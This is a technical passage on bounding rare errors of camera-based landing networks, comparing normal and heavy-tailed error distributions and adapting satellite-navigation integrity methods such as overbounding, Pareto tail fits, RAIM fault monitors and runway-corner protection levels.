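That small increase depends on how quickly the normal distribution's tails fall. Suppose two perception networks both have a bound of 0.6 m at a coverage of 0.997, like the toy lane network in the first section. The first network's errors are normally distributed. The second network's errors have the same distribution up to 0.6 m, but beyond that the probability of exceeding a given size is inversely proportional to the cube of that size, so doubling the size divides the probability by eight.

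| Share of errors that are larger | Normal tail | Cubic tail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 1,000 | 0.60 m | 0.60 m |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.67 m | 0.87 m |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.79 m | 1.86 m |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.99 m | 8.7 m |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.08 m | 18.6 m |

The one-in-ten-million error is 1.8 times the bound for the first network and 31 times the bound for the second. The lane edge is 1.8 m from the centre, so the first error is smaller than the distance to the edge, while the second would put the car's estimated position off the road.

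The two networks have identical histograms of errors up to 0.6 m. In a test of 1,000 images, only about three errors lie beyond that point, and they are weak evidence of the tail's shape. With the cubic tail, all three would be below 0.8 m about one time in five, so that result would not be enough to conclude that the tail is normal.

With 10,000 images and about 30 exceedances, an engineer could easily distinguish these two tails. But beyond 0.79 m, where the data run out, the first network's tail might still start to fall as the inverse cube of the error. Its one-in-ten-million error would then be 7.9 m instead of 1.08 m. More data let the engineer measure rarer errors, but she still has to guess the tail's shape over a factor of 1,000 in probability, from one in 10,000 to one in ten million.

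Inflating the standard deviation raises the bound, but not by enough. To cover the second network's errors up to the one-in-10,000 level, an engineer would have to raise σ from 0.20 to 0.48 m. Multiplying 0.48 m by 5.33 gives a bound of 2.6 m, a seventh of the true one-in-ten-million error.

### Thirty million approaches

An engineer can set a bound without extrapolating by using the tolerance-limit formula that gave 998 samples for a coverage of 0.997. To show with 95% confidence that at most one error in ten million exceeds the bound, the engineer needs about 30 million independent samples, none of which exceeds it.

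The trade magazine GPS World equates a probability of one in ten million per 150-second approach to one event in 47.5 years. Thirty million approaches flown one after another would take about 142 years. A hundred receivers on the ground could record that much data in 17 months, but neighbouring receivers share many atmospheric delays, so their errors are not fully independent and the data would contain fewer independent samples.

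A simulator is much faster. At the speed of Chakraborty and Bansal's runway study, 30 million images would take about eight days. But these would be single images rather than whole approaches, and they would show only the conditions built into the simulator.

### What the extrapolation assumes

The normal tail is usually an assumption, and often a doubtful one. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (2026) notes that satellite errors beyond two or three standard deviations typically occur more often than a normal distribution predicts, even when it fits the centre well. Inside GNSS calls it very optimistic to assume that errors too rare to observe are no more frequent than a normal tail predicts. The inflated σ gives some margin, but nobody can measure how much remains at a probability of one in ten million.

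Real errors can also violate DeCleene's conditions on shape. A signal that bounces off a building travels further than a direct one, so reflections can affect positive and negative errors differently. Rare atmospheric conditions can add a second peak to the error distribution, far from zero. *Paired overbounding and application to GPS augmentation* (Rife, Pullen and colleagues, 2004) handles such errors by using one bounding distribution for each side. A common version uses two normal distributions with the same σ, one shifted left and the other shifted right. This pair remains valid when the receiver combines satellites, even if the real errors are lopsided or have several peaks, but the shifts make the protection level larger.

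Both methods still require the errors from different satellites to be independent. Inside GNSS says this is virtually never true, because satellites share atmospheric delays and local reflections. In an extreme case, if nine errors are always equal and push the position in the same direction, their sum has three times the standard deviation that the formula for independent errors gives. The combined error would exceed 5.33 times the calculated standard deviation about once in 13 cases instead of once in ten million.

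Dependence between errors over time causes a separate problem when a navigation system carries information from one measurement to the next. *Overbounding GNSS INS Integration with Unknown Gauss Markov Error Parameters* (2020) points out that bounds designed for single moments are not guaranteed to hold in such a system. A camera system that smooths its estimates over successive frames would have the same problem.

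### Fitting the tail separately

Extreme value theory offers an alternative to the normal tail. For most common distributions, the part beyond a high enough threshold u approaches a generalized Pareto distribution. Given that an error exceeds u, the probability that it does so by more than y is approximately

(1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β sets the scale and ξ determines how heavy the tail is. As ξ approaches zero, the tail becomes exponential. The cubic tail above has ξ = 1/3, and a negative ξ means that errors have a maximum size.

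Larson, Gebre-Egziabher and Rife combined a normal centre with Pareto tails in 2019. Inside GNSS reports that their bound fitted five years of errors between two GPS ground stations much better than a single normal distribution did. It also gave a lower protection level, because σ no longer had to be large enough to cover the tails. A more recent method fits a mixture of two normal distributions, a narrow one for the centre and a wide one for the tails. *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025) describes this bound as tighter than a single normal distribution for heavy-tailed errors. The bound also remains valid when the receiver adds independent errors together.

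The Pareto fit estimates the tail shape instead of assuming it, but the estimate can be very imprecise. Suppose an engineer tests the cubic-tailed network on 10,000 images and fits ξ to the 30 errors above 0.6 m. The standard error of ξ is about 0.24. The true one-in-ten-million error is 18.6 m, but even if β is correct, the fit gives 4 m when ξ is one standard error too low and about 130 m when it is one standard error too high.

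Raising the threshold makes the theory more accurate but leaves fewer errors to fit. The fit also cannot account for a kind of failure that is absent from the data, such as the one caused by the runway's side strip. Using the fit in aviation is also difficult in practice because existing receivers calculate protection levels with equations that assume normal tails.

### Faults, monitors and six seconds

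Satellite engineers treat events such as a runaway satellite clock as faults, rather than fitting them into the same distribution as other errors. They estimate how often these faults occur and build monitors to detect them.

The FAA panel estimated that GPS has historically had about three faults a year, or roughly one per 100,000 hours for each satellite. If a receiver uses ten satellites during a 150-second approach, the probability that one of them develops a fault is about 4 in a million. If every fault is large enough to be dangerous, the monitors can miss at most about one in 40 of them to keep the risk of a dangerous vertical error below 1 in 10 million.

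Some monitors are on the ground. Another, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), runs on the aircraft and compares each satellite's measurement with the others. The receiver must use at least four satellites to calculate a position, so each extra one provides a check. If one measurement is inconsistent with the rest, the receiver can reject it or raise an alarm.

Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS* defines the time-to-alert as the longest permitted delay between an error exceeding the protection level and the user receiving an alarm. The European augmentation system, EGNOS, meets the six-second limit for a Category I approach. The FAA panel defines information as hazardously misleading only if the error exceeds the protection level for longer than the time-to-alert. Under the six-second limit, an error that exceeds the protection level for three seconds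 is therefore not hazardously misleading, but it would add 30 exceedances to the coverage statistics of a network that produces ten estimates per second.

RAIM can miss a fault that affects all measurements consistently. The panel's example is an error in the data that relate the satellites' orbits to the rotating Earth. The measurements would agree with one another, but the calculated position would be wrong.

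### Runway corners in place of satellites

The same kind of consistency check can be applied to camera images. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that marks the four corners of a runway in an image and gives a standard deviation for each coordinate. A solver finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the marked corners, then calculates where the corners should appear from there. Large differences between the calculated and marked corners suggest that the network has made a mistake.

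In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No aircraft position could fit both ends, so the check rejected the image. Valentin and colleagues introduced the same mistake into the network's output for their 1,261 validation images, and the check clearly separated the altered cases from the originals.

Detecting faults does not give a limit on the errors that remain. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, added one. For each element of position and orientation, their protection level is

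gλ + kσ.

The first term allows for the worst fault that the check could miss. In this term, g is the error that the fault causes per unit of disagreement it creates among the corners, and λ is the disagreement at which the check misses a fault with the permitted probability. The second term allows for ordinary pixel noise, as in the satellite formula.

Bruvik and colleagues allowed a total risk of 1 in 100,000 and divided it equally between noise and faults. They assumed that each corner is faulty in 1 of 10,000 images, so about 4 images in 10,000 contain a fault. The check can therefore miss at most 1.25% of faults. With these settings, k is about 4.6 and λ is about 7.

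They applied the formula to a simulated runway 3 km long and 50 m wide, with normally distributed noise of one pixel in each coordinate. No network or real image was involved. At a distance of 2 km, the protection levels were:

| Direction | Orientation estimated from the image | Orientation known from other sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Along the runway | over 700 m | under 140 m |
| Sideways | 24 to 52 m | about 2.5 m |
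| Vertical | 24 to 52 m | about 6 m |

The error along the runway is the largest because moving the aircraft forward and changing its pitch have almost the same effect on the image. Even with a known orientation, the horizontal error of 140 m is far above the 40 m alert limit for a Category I approach, though the vertical error of 6 m would be within the vertical limit.

At a distance of 1 km, with the orientation estimated from the image, increasing the number of runway points from four to 30 reduced the protection level along the runway from over 400 m to below 26 m. The level is also proportional to the pixel noise. Valentin and colleagues found that their network's standard deviations should be about 20% larger, which would raise a protection level of 26 m to about 31 m.

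Tightening the permitted risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million would raise the single-fault protection level for four corners by only about 20%, because the formula assumes normal noise. Simultaneous faults in two corners would be a bigger problem. If corners fail independently, such faults occur in about 6 of 100 million images, which is more than half of the stricter limit. Four corners provide too little redundancy for a protection level that covers them.

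### Why image errors fit the satellite model less well

Corners probably do not fail independently. When the network misplaces the far end of a runway, it moves two corners together, as in the 184 m example. If that were the usual kind of fault, double faults would be about as common as single ones, at around 1 in 10,000 images instead of 6 in 100 million. The check happened to catch the fault in that example, but the four-corner protection level does not cover it.

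Satellites have separate clocks and transmitters, whereas all the corners come from one image and one network. Glare, fog or a misread runway edge can therefore shift the corners together. Valentin and colleagues found that the check becomes less sensitive as the pixel errors become more correlated, and cannot detect a fault at all if they are perfectly correlated. Adding more points along the same edge might then reduce the calculated protection level far more than the real error.

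The error distribution is also harder to overbound. A network that sometimes follows a side strip instead of the centreline has one cluster of errors near zero and another near the distance between the two. An engineer can treat the second cluster as a fault, but then needs to know how often the fault occurs, and at a particular spot on a particular runway it may occur every time.

For satellites, engineers can estimate fault rates from years of monitoring. Bruvik and colleagues note that neural-network corner predictions have no comparable record, so the fault rate they use for them, 1 in 10,000, is an assumption. If none of the 1,261 validation images had contained a fault, and all were independent, we could conclude only that fewer than about 24 images in 10,000 contain one, at 95% confidence. Confirming the assumed rate of 4 faulty images in 10,000 would take about 7,500 independent images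 without a fault.

*PASS* (2026) describes a simulator for collecting more data. It generates camera approaches at several airports and supplies the measurement errors needed for integrity calculations, but does not calculate the risk itself. A fault rate measured in the simulator would still have to be confirmed on real runways. Retraining the network can also change the rate, so each new version needs a new record, whereas a satellite's record stays relevant for years because the satellite keeps the same clock.
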